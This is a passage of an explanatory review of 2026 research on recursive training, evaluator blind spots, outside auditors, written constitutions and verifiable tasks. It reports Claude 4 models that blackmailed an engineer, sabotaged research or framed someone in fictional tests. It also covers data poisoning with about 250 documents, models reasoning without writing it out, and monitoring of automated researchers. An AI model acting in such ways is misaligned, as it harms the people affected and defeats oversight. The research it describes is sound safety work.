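A lineage can keep nearly all its variety by this measure and still lose most of its rare knowledge. Even an item that arrives can disappear again when the next model samples from the mixture. Developers can get more out of their real data by concentrating it on a subject they want to protect. In a simulation with ten topics, Gilestro kept about half of one topic's rare items by using all the real data on that topic, but only 7% by spreading the same amount over all ten. This helps only if developers know which subject is at risk, which they don't when the problem is a blind spot.

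Trained networks copy imperfectly, and some need more real data than the formula suggests. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each successor on its predecessor's drawings. Without real data, the models drew only one kind by the fifteenth generation, but with about 10% real digits they kept all thirty. The idealised model needed about 5% to keep most of its variety. Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's tendency to exaggerate whatever is already common.

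The count rule also applies to harmful material. Gilestro cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

All of this concerns losses by chance. The share of outside data does matter when the error comes from an evaluator's taste, because taste acts on every example and a handful of real ones can't offset it. In the earlier example of a favoured style, the style settled at a higher level when less of the data came from outside. With ten outside examples among two million, the style would take over almost completely.

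Real data can also correct the evaluator's standard. In another simulation, Gilestro let 60 artificial agents adapt for 80 generations. The agents came close to the best possible solution when true performance counted towards their scores, but settled confidently on a poor one when only agreement with the other agents counted. As Gilestro points out, a rule that rewards agreement is bound to produce agreement, so the simulation illustrates the danger but does not measure how likely it is in real training.

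### Another model as auditor

Human checks are slow and expensive, so developers might ask a model from another family to check the evaluator. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They gave it multiple-choice questions containing one of four misleading cues: a claim about what most people chose (bandwagon), an expert endorsement (authority), an irrelevant remark (distraction) or the user's own opinion (sycophancy). A second model, which wasn't told to look for bias, then read the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer.

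The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with 200 questions for each cue.

| Auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

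In 13 of the 20 combinations of auditor and cue, the outside auditor lowered accuracy. GPT-4o helped most against bandwagon and authority cues, and GLM-5 helped most against sycophancy. A model's resistance to bias was a poor predictor of how well it audited. For example, Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the bandwagon questions correctly alone but only 40% after reading Qwen's reasoning, which is lower than either model scored alone. The experiment doesn't show why.

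Wang and colleagues then chose an auditor for each bias, using half the questions to choose and the other half to test the choice. Accuracy reached 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no auditor. But this method requires someone to know in advance which bias affects each question, so it could reduce a known bias but can't be used to choose an auditor for an undiscovered blind spot.

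Wang and colleagues also conclude that auditing within a model family is not enough, but their evidence is thin. In their only test of it, Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The pair averaged 81% over the four cues, slightly below the average with GPT-4o as auditor but above the averages with the other four outsiders. These averages are not directly comparable, because the same-family test began with a weaker judge. Nobody tested Qwen2.5-72B as an auditor of its own answers.

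Outside auditors helped more when Qwen had to choose the better of two responses after the user had stated a preference, a task closer to preference training. All five auditors raised Qwen's accuracy, from 25.5% to between 45% and 53%. GPT-4o scored 58.5% alone, so using it as the evaluator would have worked better than auditing Qwen.

Several verifiers can vote instead, but the vote is less reliable when their mistakes are correlated. Kuai and colleagues found that judges were more likely to over-endorse a model's answers when their failures overlapped with that model's (a correlation of about 0.5). The researchers then gave less weight to verifiers that resembled one another or the model under test. Suppose two of three equally capable verifiers nearly always make the same mistakes. In a simple majority vote, their shared mistakes always win. If the method cuts their weights to 0.4 each,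 the third verifier can outvote them by 1 to 0.8. In their experiment, this kind of weighting improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote.

Auditors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model writing that reasoning down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is now putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

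### Lineages that learn from one another

Other models can enter a lineage as teachers as well as auditors. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and both on a shared collection of books. Over 15 further generations, they trained both models on a mix of the original data and text that the two models had written.

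The table shows how each model's prediction error changed between the first and last generations. Lower is better.

| | No model-written text | Half model-written | All model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
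| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

With an even mixture, each model improved at the other's subject and lost little in its own. Vu and colleagues also proved, for linear regression, that a model can sometimes use other models' output to fill a gap left by its own data, without seeing their private data. This is good evidence that an outside lineage can correct a blind spot caused by missing data.

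But the models also grew more alike. On a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning, the similarity of their answers rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the shared books. As two lineages converge, each can learn less from the other, much as apprentices gain nothing from a second master who uses the same method. They may also become worse at auditing each other. The experiment had no evaluator, so it does not show whether their grading preferences would converge too.

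Training a model on more human-picked images can make it please its own users less when many of its model-made training images come from an outside lineage. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators whose simulated users had opposite tastes, for warm and cool colours. In each round, half the training images were real and half were images that the simulated users had picked. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model 2,000 more picked images per round. This raised its score for pleasing its own users when no more than 30% of its model-made images came from the other generator, but lowered the score when the share was larger. The extra images also reduced the share of real ones from 50% to 40%, so the number of picked images was not the only change.

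One reason is that images picked from the other generator can pull the model towards the wrong taste. Another is that side effects can return through the other model. Suppose extra curation makes the first model's pictures one unit warmer and two units darker, and the other generator responds to each unit of darkness in a way that makes them 0.8 units cooler. The total effect on warmth is then 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the pictures end up cooler even though the users' choices favoured warmer ones.

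Zhang and colleagues found no such reversal in a test with two small language models, one that summarised articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each model's score on its own task barely changed. They also proved that, with enough real data, the result differs from training on real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the share of model-made data.

Developers can also combine two models by averaging their parameters. Gilestro tried this with three lineages that learned the same six skills in different orders. Lineages that had to merge with another lineage in every generation fell from 65% accuracy to 27%. Those that could skip unhelpful merges reached 79%, about the same as lineages that never merged. Merging with outsiders gave these selective lineages an early lead but no lasting advantage, because every lineage eventually learned all six skills.

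### Written principles

A written set of principles could act as an anchor because the text stays the same when a new model takes over the grading. Anthropic has such a document, called a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used it in *Teaching Claude Why* to address the behavior of Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

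Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar temptations, after a language model had removed those in which the AI gave in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used in training worked even less well. They think that this preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of how to behave in such situations. This is an example from a real laboratory of an evaluator sharing a blind spot with the model it was supposed to correct.

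The researchers got much better results from examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The same model could produce much better training data when it revised its work against a written standard. However, the comparison removed the whole rewriting step, so it can't separate the effect of the constitution from the benefit of a second attempt.

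Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a test on smaller models, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning. Researchers at Anthropic found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents about different principles. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which training on documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more.

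The constitution is fixed, but models still had to interpret it when they wrote the documents about it and rewrote the answers. If Claude misunderstood a passage, its successor could learn the misunderstanding along with the rule.

Researchers also disagree about how far this training carries over. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem. Training directly on situations like those in the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They found that teaching the reasons for good behaviour carried over better.

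Both can be right, since principles may transfer better than examples alone and still leave much of a model's behaviour unchanged. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues mostly used two older models and a limited set of tests, so they support written principles as a useful correction but don't show that principles will prevent errors nobody has tested for.

### Tasks that a computer can check

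A program that checks answers does not acquire the habits of the model it checks. In the final version of *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), the small model described earlier predicted what its own programs would print, and a code interpreter corrected it. Each round added the programs that the model got wrong at least once in four attempts to a training set, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set. After three rounds and 2,100 programs, accuracy on 2,340 new questions rose from 8.3% to 16.7%.

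The new questions mattered because the earlier exam consisted of questions the original model had failed. The first round appeared to bring a large gain on that exam, but on the new questions accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. It is also unclear whether repeating the loop helped beyond providing more data. A single round of training on 2,100 programs the original model had proposed reached 14.6%, and the difference of about two points from the repeated loop was inconclusive.

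The method produced no gain on tasks in code repositories or for a larger, 27-billion-parameter agent. It also left the choice of questions to the model, so the interpreter could correct a wrong prediction but could not reveal a feature of the programming language that the questions never covered. Taking topics from the language's manual reduced this risk, but reducing it would be harder for a subject without a manual.

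Many traits that matter in an evaluator's successor, such as flattery or excessive confidence, have no program to check them. Developers can still keep the test away from the model that does the training. Anthropic did this with the automated researchers mentioned earlier. According to *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, it judged Claude's methods for correcting other models partly on tests that Claude had not seen during its research. Anthropic also forbade Claude from training its own alignment directly into the other models, and had a monitoring agent read every method before it ran. The ban closes the most direct route for Claude's blind spots to reach the other models, but Claude still chose the methods.
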